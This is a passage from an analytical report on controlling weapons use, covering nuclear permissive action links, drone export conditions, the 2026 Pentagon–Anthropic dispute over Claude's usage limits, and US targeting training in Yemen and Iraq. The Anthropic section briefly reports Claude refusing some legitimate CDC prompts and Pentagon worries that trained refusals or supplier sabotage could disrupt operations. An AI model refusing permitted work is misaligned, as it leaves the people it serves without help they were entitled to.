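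Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives some reason to doubt that date. He writes that early Soviet weapons had no such blocking devices, which came "much later". He also finds that Soviet planners paid little attention to command procedures during most of the 1960s. He gives no year for the first locks, so Ding may still be right, but the evidence that the Soviets responded quickly to the American idea is weak.

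Even with a firm date, it would be hard to tell whether the American idea led the Soviet Union to adopt locks, because the Soviet Union had its own reasons to want them. At first, special units kept most warheads in storage, away from the missiles, so locks were less necessary. In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union began to put missiles in silos with their warheads mounted, and the missile crews took custody of complete weapons. The leadership then needed a way to stop crews from acting alone, whether or not Soviet scientists had heard about the American solution. Podvig reports that the designers of the new command system required an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

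Showing that the American idea mattered would require evidence from inside the Soviet programme, such as a design document that mentions the idea or an engineer who remembers hearing of it. Without such evidence, the record is equally consistent with the Soviet Union having borrowed the concept and with its having developed the same device because it had the same problem.

There is better evidence that Soviet locks existed by the end of the Cold War. In September 1991 Blair and Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet expert on nuclear targeting, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991), all Soviet long-range weapons had electronic locks, including those on submarines, while American submarine missiles had none. The Soviet Union had supposedly got the idea from the United States, yet it had applied locks more widely to its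 long-range weapons. Its 15,000 smaller battlefield weapons had fewer safeguards.

The attempted coup that prompted the hearing also showed the limits of locks. In Sokolski and Tertrais, Nikolai Sokov describes how the plotters cut off Mikhail Gorbachev's communications and took the portable console he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike, leaving him without it for about 73 hours. Near Khabarovsk, in the far east of the country, staff from the separate directorate in charge of warheads put nuclear weapons on aircraft. The aircrews received envelopes with arming codes and had to be ready to take off an hour after an order.

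A lock keeps out people who lack the code, but it offers no protection if the people who issue the code have no right to do so. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* distinguishes the codes that authorised a Soviet strike from those that enabled the missiles to fire, and argues that military commanders had more power over the weapons than political leaders did. Blair testified that the heads of the navy, air force and rocket forces had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that so much had depended on them.

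Pakistan's later choices are harder to establish. DNA India's *The man who secures Pak nukes* cites an Italian arms-control organisation's report that General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, had said the country's weapons had no permissive action links. The blog post *Security of Pakistani nuclear weapons* quotes an article describing a Pakistani system that was less sophisticated than the American locks but reliable enough to prevent unauthorised arming. Both accounts are second-hand. They could both be true if Pakistan lacked American-style locks but used a simpler method of its own.

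### An AI equivalent of the lock

Those who have looked to the locks as a model for AI safety include the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and one of its members, Jason Matheny, who later became head of RAND. In a 2025 commentary, RAND draws the comparison and argues that the United States may want to make its competitors' AI safer out of self-interest, and that it should build relationships with Chinese experts before it needs them.

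In the early 1960s, the United States shared the idea of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union. The commentary describes this as sharing the lock technology, which would have been much harder. Many AI safety methods resemble the later locks, because they are part of how the system works and are hard to separate from what makes it useful.

RAND gives several examples of safety work that can serve other purposes. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it respect certain values, but the same method will instil whatever values the developer prefers. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack can also serve as training material for cyberattacks. Research into a model's internal workings, which aims to show whether the model is safe, has occasionally led to more efficient designs.

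Chinese researchers may well discover the same methods themselves. RAND sees some truth in this but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important. That argument is weaker for methods that are already public, because there is no lead to protect.

The examples below apply Ding's distinction to safeguards that AI decision-support systems for targeting might use. For each safeguard, they separate what another force would need to be told from what it would have to work out for itself.

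| Safeguard | What another force needs to be told | What it must develop itself | What the sender risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer's code before a target can go forward for attack | The idea | Access controls and a rule on who holds the code | Very little |
| False targets planted among real ones to test analysts | The idea | Convincing false targets and time for the tests | Very little, if its own results stay secret |
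| A warning when the model is likely to be wrong | The general method | Trials with its own sensors, terrain and targets | Test data that show where its model fails |
| Training a language model to refuse some requests | General methods, many of them public | Training examples and repeated testing | Techniques that can also improve a rival's models |

The code and the planted targets resemble the 1962 lock. An official could describe either one in a speech, and a competent force could build it without foreign parts. Because the force would write its own software, it would not have to fear a foreign kill switch. That fear also motivates some European interest in alternatives to American products.

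The warning system is more like a modern lock. If a state wanted to show a rival how to tell when a vision model is unreliable, its most useful evidence would be its own test results, such as the drop in early Maven's accuracy in snow. But the rival could also use those results to decide when to move its tanks. An ally might receive them after years of joint work, but it would still need to run its own trials because its cameras and its enemies' vehicles would be different.

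The comparison with nuclear locks is also limited because software is easier to alter. A warhead lock is hard to remove because it is buried inside a device that breaks when someone tampers with it. Ordinary software has no such protection, so a force that controls the code can remove a check. An AI lock would therefore work best for a government that wanted to keep it and needed to control only its own subordinates.

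Second, a lock controls who can use a weapon, while many worries about targeting software concern what authorised users do with it. The lock will open for a commander who has the code, even if the software has mistaken a farmer's truck for a rocket launcher. A state could adopt the lock in full and still have analysts who approve every label they see.

The readiness objection also applies to military AI. RAND compares safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes", which may help Chinese organisations to drive faster and more dangerously. Suppose better testing cut a system's wrong nominations from 4% to 2%. If the force used to nominate 100 targets a day and now trusted the system with 300, wrong nominations would rise from four a day to six, and more people could die even though the safeguard worked as intended. A country deciding whether to share such a safeguard would need to estimate how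 widely the recipient would use the system without it, as American officials had to do with Pakistan.

RAND recommends starting with less technical subjects, such as how to manage risks and report incidents. It adds that the United States could learn from China about reporting incidents, since China's three existing AI regulations all required some form of it.

The nuclear record gives this advice some support. Hecker credits cooperation with the United States for helping China develop a modern system of nuclear regulation and improve the security of its nuclear materials, although China never received the locks. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes similar later work between Stanford University and Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, which included protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism.

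Even this cooperation has proved fragile. NTI (2026), an American nuclear security organisation, writes that strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the two countries. Experts still met unofficially in July 2026, at a centre outside Beijing that the two governments had jointly opened ten years earlier.

Those talks had the advantage of a common enemy, the thief or terrorist who might get nuclear material. Two armed forces that expect to fight each other have no common enemy when they discuss targeting software. They do both want to avoid attacks that neither government ordered, so an exchange on military AI would probably have to begin there. Neither side has the same direct interest in how carefully the other checks for civilians.

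## Conditions attached to a sale: armed drones and AI models

A seller that cares how a buyer will treat civilians can write conditions into the contract on how the product is used. Unlike a lock built into the product, these conditions don't physically prevent forbidden uses, so they work only if the buyer intends to keep its word or fears what the seller will do if it doesn't.

Suppose a government buys ten armed drones and promises to use them only as the law of war allows. A year later, one of them hits a market. The seller must first find out what happened. Fragments of the missile may show who made it, but the buyer holds the video and the radio logs. The seller must then decide whether the strike broke the promise, because the law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians but not every attack that kills them. If the strike did break it, the seller can't take the drones back, but it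 can penalize the buyer by withholding missiles, spare parts and upgrades. That hurts the buyer only if nobody else will supply them, and the seller loses money and influence.

Canada allowed a Canadian company to sell Turkey the camera and targeting sensor for the Bayraktar TB2 drone, and Turkey gave assurances about where the sensors would end up. In 2020, Azerbaijan flew drones carrying these sensors in its war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Canada suspended the export permits, investigated, and cancelled them in April 2021 because this use broke the assurances. Few sellers have enforced a condition so clearly. But the Turkish company Aselsan made its own sensor, and Turkey kept building and exporting the drone.

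### What the United States asked of drone buyers

In February 2015 the US State Department announced a policy on exports of military drones that included principles for their proper use. Buyers had to follow international law, including human rights law where it applied. They could use armed drones in operations involving force only with a lawful basis, such as self-defence. They could not use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own population. Where appropriate, they had to train operators to reduce the risk of unintended harm.

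The first three principles mostly restate duties the buyer already has. They are useful to the seller because a buyer that breaks international law also breaks a promise to Washington, which can then stop deliveries without waiting for a court. Under the training principle, the buyer agrees to something it might not otherwise do, but the principle sets no standard for how good the training must be.

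Monitoring was the weak part of the policy. The policy allowed for extra checks on how buyers used the drones, but the two standing US programmes for monitoring exported arms mainly check whether the buyer has kept the equipment secure and has not passed it on, which does not show how the buyer has used it.

In October 2016 the United States tried to get other exporters to accept similar terms through a declaration on the export and use of armed drones, which more than 50 states eventually joined. The declaration affirmed that international law applies to these weapons, called on exporters to consider a buyer's record of keeping its obligations, and encouraged states to report their sales. It was not binding and created no inspector or penalty. China, Russia and Israel did not join, so a buyer that disliked the American terms could still buy from China or Israel, two of the most important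 drone makers.

The United States later loosened its rules in several steps. In 2018 the first Trump administration let American companies sell armed drones directly to foreign governments instead of through the US government. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states, still set a strong presumption against exporting drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In 2020 the administration decided to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, the best-known American armed drone, as part of a less restricted category. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft.

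These steps mostly changed which sales the government would approve, and how quickly. A state can relax its rules on who may buy without relaxing what buyers must promise. In practice the two are connected, because an exporter competing for customers has less reason to question a buyer about a strike.

### Sellers that asked for less

Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann compiled a global dataset on armed drones for *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022). By their count, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. After China began exporting them, non-democracies became more likely to acquire armed drones.

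Turkey then became a large exporter too. Baykar, which makes the TB2, says it has signed export contracts for the drone with more than 30 countries. This is the company's own count of contracts, so it can't simply be added to the scholars' figures, but it shows how much the choice of suppliers has grown.

Neither China nor Turkey publishes its drone contracts. China's stated principles for arms exports are that a sale should support the buyer's legitimate self-defence, not harm regional stability and not interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. The last principle makes it awkward for China to set terms on how a government uses drones at home, where many buyers use them. Turkey does refuse some customers for political reasons, and Baykar's chief executive has said that the company would never supply Russia, but these refusals don't limit whom accepted customers may attack.

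Three episodes show what importing states have done with these weapons:

- In January 2022 an Ethiopian drone struck a school compound in Dedebit, in the Tigray region, where displaced people were sheltering. Human Rights Watch counted at least 57 civilians killed. Investigators identified fragments of a Turkish-made bomb that the TB2 carries.
- Between August and November 2023, according to Human Rights Watch, Burkina Faso's forces hit two crowded markets and a funeral with Turkish-made drones. At least 60 civilians died. The government said it had struck Islamist fighters.
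- In December 2023 a Nigerian army drone hit a religious celebration in the village of Tudun Biri. Officials counted at least 85 dead, and Amnesty International put the figure at about 120. The army said it had mistaken the gathering for the activity of armed bandits.

The public does not know what Ethiopia promised when it bought the drones. Turkey and Ethiopia signed a military cooperation agreement in August 2021. That December, Reuters reported that American officials had raised concerns with Turkey about the sales. Turkey is not known to have penalised Ethiopia or Burkina Faso after the strikes. Nigeria had bought armed drones from both China and Turkey, so it is hard to link the Tudun Biri strike to one seller's terms.

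These cases can't prove that stricter conditions would have saved lives. The United States has sold armed drones mainly to close allies with well-funded air forces, so if those buyers kill fewer civilians, the reason may be the kind of buyers they are rather than the conditions they accepted. Promises to Washington have also failed with other weapons, such as the bombs Saudi Arabia dropped in Yemen. At Tudun Biri, the army seems to have misidentified its target. A promise to obey the law would have helped only if it had led the army to train its operators better or to look for longer before firing.

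### Did refusing to sell only move the buyers?

Officials who wanted looser American rules argued that refusals had led buyers to choose China instead. Good evidence supports part of this claim. The United Arab Emirates could get only an unarmed version of the American Predator, and it bought armed Chinese drones. Jordan also turned to China after the United States refused its request. Turkey wanted armed American drones, met opposition in Congress, and built up its own industry, which now sells to dozens of other countries. The refusal may have helped create this competitor, but Turkey had wanted its own drone industry anyway and might have become an exporter even if Congress had agreed.

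Most buyers who had gone elsewhere did not come back when the United States loosened its drone export rules in 2018 and 2020, and Turkey's exports grew fastest after those changes. This suggests that American refusals were only one reason buyers went elsewhere, although the evidence is imperfect because American approvals remained slow and Congress could still object. Price is another obvious reason, since a Chinese or Turkish drone could cost a few million dollars and a Reaper cost many times that. Many of Turkey's African customers were never likely to buy Reapers on any terms.

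The buyers also did not always get an equal substitute. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them. The same year, a US inspector general reported that Iraq could fully operate only one of its more than ten Chinese CH-4 drones because of maintenance problems. A refusal to sell can therefore limit what an air force can do, at least for a while, even if it buys drones elsewhere.

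The US refusal to sell armed drones delayed some buyers and left others with worse ones, but it seldom stopped a determined state from getting them. By refusing, the United States also gave up the leverage that comes from supplying parts and training. The value of that leverage depends on whether Washington would have used it, and a government that fears losing customers to China may hesitate to punish them.

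### When the seller is a company and the buyer is the Pentagon

A government sets the conditions when it sells armed drones to a foreign buyer, but a company that sells AI models may set conditions for its own government, which can pass laws, cancel contracts and punish the supplier. This happened in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the conditions. The version for national security customers had looser terms than the commercial product and permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

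In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment on its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. The company also held that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

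The demand soon became general policy. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy under the Pentagon's other name, the Department of War (2026). He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* reports that they had 180 days to do so and quotes the strategy's call for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

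The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in either of the forbidden uses, mass domestic surveillance and the deployment of autonomous weapons, and called the clause "a simple, common-sense request". The dispute was therefore largely about who would decide what was allowed. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that their concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department.

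He also gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. He would then be treating as essential a company that he had also threatened to label a danger to national security.

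Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

The Pentagon had alternatives, though fewer than drone buyers have. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) noted just before the deadline that Claude was the only AI model on several classified systems, which gave Anthropic some leverage. That leverage did not last long, as OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. Other model-makers accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

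OpenAI said it had kept limits too, and the Council on Foreign Relations lists three: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main rival and had just lost the customer, called the safeguards in the deal "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Asked what would happen if the government broke the terms, OpenAI said it could end the contract but did not expect that to happen. A drone exporter has the same remedy, which depends on the supplier learning of the breach.

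### How the courts divided

The government had used two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures provisionally in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, that it had not given the company a chance to respond first, and that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had based its case on a four-page memorandum dated three days after the president's order. Two days after writing it, the official responsible emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

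The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. took a different view of the parallel designation and in April declined to suspend it. The court weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her reading, the law does not count a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

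On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Meanwhile the California ruling remained in effect. In practice, the situation seems close to the one MeriTalk described in April, when two earlier rulings had also reached opposite results. Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon contracts, and contractors may not use Claude for Pentagon work, but they may use it elsewhere and other agencies may buy it.

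The judges disagreed about how far the government may go against a company that insists on its conditions. Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two limits were wise, and neither ruling obliges the Pentagon to buy on a supplier's terms. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor.

### What the limits could have done

The litigation also showed that the conditions were weak in practice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found them purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter the model or shut it down once the Pentagon had it. A drone exporter can at least examine photographs of wreckage, but nothing at the site of a strike shows that a language model helped select the target, so the supplier may never learn that its product was involved.

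The Pentagon had feared the reverse, that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The same worry about a hidden kill switch made states reluctant to accept foreign nuclear locks, but the Pentagon was better able to check for one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before approving it, and an approved model does not change by itself. In the California case, the government eventually dropped the claim about a shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a later version. A supplier does have some power to enforce its terms at that point, because it can decline to provide the next model, much as a drone maker can withhold spare parts.

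A supplier can also build a restriction into the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests. This works even when the supplier can't see what the customer is doing. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. According to Courthouse News, the Pentagon cited such refusals, and restrictions it could not monitor, as reasons for the designation. The objection has some force, because an officer can read a contract before an operation but may discover a trained refusal only during one.

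For AI decision-support systems, the wording of the limits matters more than their enforcement. Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but that did not cover most targeting work in which a commander still approves each strike. Neither limit set a minimum time for a person to review each target. If reviewers had begun approving targets by reflex, Anthropic would have had no way of knowing.

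### Who should decide

The first argument for leaving these decisions to elected governments is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut the budget, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. A supplier also lacks the secret intelligence that might explain why an operation is necessary. If each supplier set its own rules, a commander's options would depend on which company had won the contract. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses when the military depends on that supplier.

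Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to wait for a supplier's approval during a missile attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but requiring the supplier's consent for an exception could still give it a say in those decisions.

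Defenders of supplier limits argue that the developer has trained and tested the model and seen it fail, so it may be better placed than the customer to judge which tasks the model can't do safely. Manufacturers routinely state what their products are not fit for. Defenders also argue that a company is free to decline work it thinks wrong, provided the customer can go elsewhere, and Anthropic had offered to help its customer do so.

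Defenders also point out that "lawful" is a loose limit when the law lags behind the technology. Senator Elissa Slotkin told Axios (*Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight*, 2026) that the dispute arose because Congress had set no clear limits on AI in lethal weapon systems. Much of the restraint on the US military here comes from the Pentagon's own policies, including its directive on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite them without asking Congress. Unlike a fixed contractual limit, a clause that permits any lawful use therefore permits more whenever the Pentagon loosens its policies.

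Both arguments support legislation. A letter asking Congress to investigate, quoted in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), said that Americans should not have to rely on a private company as the last line of defence for their rights. A statute would address the complaint about unelected executives and bind every supplier equally. Until there is one, supplier limits are a poor substitute, because the Pentagon can replace any company that insists on them. Still, those limits made the Pentagon argue in public about uses it said it did not want.

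The meaning of an "any lawful use" clause would also depend on the buyer's law. A foreign force that bought the same software under the same clause would be bound by its own state's law but not by the Pentagon's internal rules. If that law required no review of targeting software, the contract would not require one either. A small state can't threaten an American company as the Pentagon did, so a supplier might find it easier to insist on conditions. But that state could turn to a Chinese developer, or download an open-weight model and run it without signing a contract.

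## Targeting restraint passed on through training and joint operations

Military planners forbidden by an arms seller to bomb hospitals still need to know where the hospitals are and what a given bomb would do to them. Armed forces pass on this knowledge through training, shared databases and officers who work side by side. The United States has used all three to spread its main procedures for limiting civilian deaths, the no-strike list and collateral damage estimation. Saudi Arabia received these procedures as a US customer during its war in Yemen, and the Netherlands worked under them as a US ally in Iraq. Both countries still killed many civilians, for different reasons.

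### How planners estimate civilian harm

Until 2009 the US military kept its no-strike policy and its method for estimating damage in separate documents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) combined them. A later edition by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) also sets out five basic questions, which in plain terms are:

1. Is this object really the military target we think it is?
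2. Are there civilians or protected places within reach of the weapon?
3. Could another weapon, or another way of using it, spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilians is the strike likely to kill or injure?
5. Is that too many for the military gain, and does a higher commander have to decide?

Suppose planners want to destroy a workshop where fighters assemble rockets. Analysts first have to use video, intercepts or informants to establish that they are looking at the workshop and not the bakery next door. They then search the no-strike list for the building and its neighbours. Planners may not attack a school on the list, although a procedure exists for changing its status if fighters move in.

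Next, the planners draw a circle around the aim point, wide enough to cover the blast, the fragments and the weapon's usual error. A large bomb might need a circle of 200 metres, which would include a school and a block of flats. A smaller bomb that explodes only once it is inside the workshop might need only 60 metres, which would exclude the school. Attacking at night would also spare the pupils, but more people would be at home in the flats.

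If the flats are still inside the circle, the planners estimate casualties from the floor area and standard figures for how many people occupy such a building by day and by night. With 500 square metres of flats inside the circle and one person per 50 square metres, ten people are at risk. If the planners expect the blast to kill or injure 40% of them, they estimate four casualties.

That number helps determine who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the defence secretary's approval. The military called such a limit a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, and removed it from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without such a limit, nothing forces officers to discuss how many deaths are acceptable. The Pentagon answered that its estimation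 process is rigorous enough without one.

The method leaves out people who happen to walk or drive past, and it cannot reliably predict secondary explosions, which occur when a bomb sets off fuel or munitions stored at the target.

Allies have written similar procedures into their own doctrine, with differences. CICDE (2014), the French joint doctrine centre, presents the estimate as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework", which suggests that a French commander should weigh the number but need not treat it as a limit. The targeting doctrine of NATO (2016) calls for particular care near places on the no-strike list. The United States entered a reservation to that paragraph because it derives the duty to minimise incidental harm from a different legal principle. Planners could ignore this disagreement in most strikes, but it meant that the United States, which had done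 most to develop the procedure, did not fully accept its allies' description of it.

### Yemen: the list without the habit

In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen to drive back the Houthis, an armed movement that had seized the capital. American and British companies supplied most of the coalition's modern aircraft and guided bombs, and American tankers refuelled its aircraft until November 2018. The American and British governments sent officers to the coalition's headquarters and trained Saudi personnel in targeting and the law of war. The United States also gave the coalition lists of places not to strike. In 2017 Saudi Arabia agreed to buy up to $750 million of further American training, which included lessons on avoiding civilian casualties.

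*Yemen* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, puts US military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from 2015 to 2021 at $54.6 billion or more. That total covers support for the two countries' armed forces as a whole, so only part of it went to the war in Yemen.

The results were poor from the start. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitoring group, recorded about 8,600 air attacks by the end of August 2016. It classed 3,577 of them as hitting military sites, 3,158 as hitting non-military sites and the rest as unclear. These figures do not show how many attacks were unlawful, because fighters can use a farm or a school. A UN panel of experts examined ten strikes from 2016 that killed at least 292 civilians. It found no evidence of a legitimate military target in eight of them, and was almost certain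 that the coalition had failed to take the required precautions in all ten. By 2021, a separate group of UN-appointed experts had counted more than 18,000 civilians killed or injured in coalition air strikes.

One explanation is that coalition officers had the no-strike list but didn't use it. The same UN-appointed experts reported in 2018 that the coalition had routinely failed to check targets against official no-strike lists.

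Another is that many strikes bypassed the people who would have checked them. Planners can vet a fixed target for days, but an aircraft already in the air may get a new target by radio and attack within minutes. Larry Lewis, who worked with the coalition as a State Department adviser, has said its safeguards were much weaker for strikes ordered in flight. The coalition's own account of its worst single attack supports him. In October 2016 its aircraft bombed a funeral hall in the capital and killed about 140 people. The coalition's investigators said that Yemeni allies had wrongly reported a gathering of Houthi leaders and insisted on an immediate attack. They said an air operations centre then ordered the strike without approval from coalition command or the usual precautions.

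The third explanation is that commanders did not care enough about restraint. The best evidence is that in August 2016 the coalition destroyed a bridge on the main road from the port of Hodeidah to the capital. Most of the UN food aid for the city came by this route, and American officials said the bridge was on a no-strike list they had given the coalition. A bridge is easy to identify and does not move, so neither a lack of skill nor a shortage of time explains the attack well. The coalition may have valued cutting a supply route more than following the American list.

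The coalition replied that it followed the law of war and that the Houthis operated among civilians. In 2016 it set up a Joint Incidents Assessment Team, which cleared the coalition in most of the cases it reviewed but admitted some errors. After a strike on a bus killed 40 boys in August 2018, the team said an order to call off the attack had arrived too late.

The suppliers were in a poor position to judge these answers. GAO found that the State Department could not show that it had investigated possible unauthorised uses of American equipment. According to WTOP's *GAO* (2022), officials at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not know how their colleagues in the two countries would get the necessary information. The State Department disputed the overall conclusion and said it had documented its oversight. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2019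 that the government had acted unlawfully by licensing arms without assessing whether past strikes had broken the law. The government then made the assessment, called the possible violations "isolated incidents" and resumed licensing in 2020.

In February 2021, President Biden decided to end American support for offensive operations in Yemen. Concern about civilian casualties contributed to the decision, according to a letter from the Department of Defense. By then the United States had advised and trained the coalition for almost six years without keeping the records that would have shown whether the advice and training worked.

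### What studies of foreign training have found

Yemen could be unusual, since few trainees go straight into an air war of that size. Researchers have looked for wider patterns, mostly in how soldiers treat their own government and population.

Joyce (2022), in *Soldiers' Dilemma*, surveyed the Armed Forces of Liberia, which the United States rebuilt after the country's civil war ended in 2003. American instructors teach foreign soldiers to respect human rights and to obey civilian leaders. Joyce ran a survey experiment, varying what soldiers heard before they answered. In her scenario, the two lessons conflicted because political leaders ordered the army to repress protests. Joyce writes in the Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that American policymakers expect trained soldiers to put human rights first. The Liberian soldiers instead put loyalty to their unit, the military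 and its shared goals first, and the effect was strongest among those with the most American training.

Soldiers with more training also expressed stronger support for the norms in general, so the training had not simply failed. They had learned the lessons but had no rule for when they conflicted. A targeting officer can face a similar conflict when a commander demands a strike on a building on a no-strike list. However, Joyce measured only what soldiers said, and orders to repress protesters at home differ from air strikes abroad. Liberia's army also owed its existence to its trainers, unlike Saudi Arabia's.

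Other studies measure conduct but provide less evidence about why it changed. Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverley examined 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 and found that American training roughly doubled the probability of an attempted coup. They argue that training makes officers more capable relative to the government they serve. The United States may train more officers in countries that are already unstable, which would exaggerate the effect, although Savage and Caverley tried to account for this.

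Oeindrila Dube and Suresh Naidu studied American military aid to Colombia by comparing municipalities with and without army bases. When aid rose by 1%, paramilitary attacks rose by about 1.5% more in municipalities with bases than in those without. Some army units worked with the paramilitaries, so the aid probably strengthened both. The study covers military aid of all kinds, and money and equipment may explain the result better than classroom instruction does.

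Grewal (2022), in *Norm Diffusion through US Military Training in Tunisia*, likewise examined norms of democracy and civilian control. None of these studies tests whether a course in collateral damage estimation leads a foreign air force to kill fewer civilians. Researchers would need strike records from before and after the course, which few air forces would share. The available findings give reason to doubt that better-trained officers will be more restrained when their commanders want something else.

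### Hawija: an ally inside the American procedure

Lack of will was little or no obstacle in the Dutch case. The Netherlands joined the American-led campaign against the Islamic State in October 2014 with F-16 fighters. The coalition used American estimation methods, and the Dutch had access to them and people who knew how to use them. Each member also kept an officer at the command centre, known as the red card holder, who could refuse a target on national grounds.

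On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The strike set off explosives stored there, and this second explosion devastated the surrounding neighbourhood. The Dutch government says at least 70 civilians were killed, and Airwars says more than 80.

The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Summary Report Commission-Sorgdrager* (2025) summarizes an independent inquiry into the bombing of Hawija, led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager. The Dutch approved the strike after the Americans advised them that civilian casualties were unlikely at night, according to Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). Just Security reports that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target and could not verify what the Americans told them. The red card holder therefore had little basis for using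 the power to refuse the strike.

The inquiry thus describes a force that had kept the full human check and still could not catch the error. The Dutch needed to know how many people lived near the factory and how much explosive was inside it. The standard method doesn't reliably predict secondary explosions, so a low casualty estimate for a building full of explosives should have prompted more questions than usual. Answering them would have required the Netherlands' own analysts and sources, which a shared procedure does not provide.

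A second Dutch strike in the same campaign shows a different weakness. According to Just Security, Central Command had estimated the likely civilian harm seven weeks before the attack. By the time of the attack, the fighters appeared to have left the building, and two families were moving out to escape the bombing. Nobody in the building survived. Seven weeks was within the coalition's limit on the age of an estimate, so the officers involved had followed the rule.

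Information about the deaths at Hawija also moved slowly, although the pilots reported possible civilian harm at once. Twelve days later, according to PAX's *Ten years after Hawija*, the Dutch defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, received an American report that judged it credible that up to 74 people had died, but parliament was not told. She also told members of parliament that the pilot could have called off the attack, but the inquiry found that the pilot had no say in the matter. The public learned of the Dutch role only in 2019.

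Responsibility for such a strike remains hard to assign. The Dutch government denied legal liability but paid for a €4 million compensation scheme after a vote in parliament. In its latest casualty report, the Department of War (2026) counts only harm from weapons that US forces operate, even when several nations plan the strike. The American total would therefore probably exclude deaths from a Dutch bomb dropped based on an American estimate.

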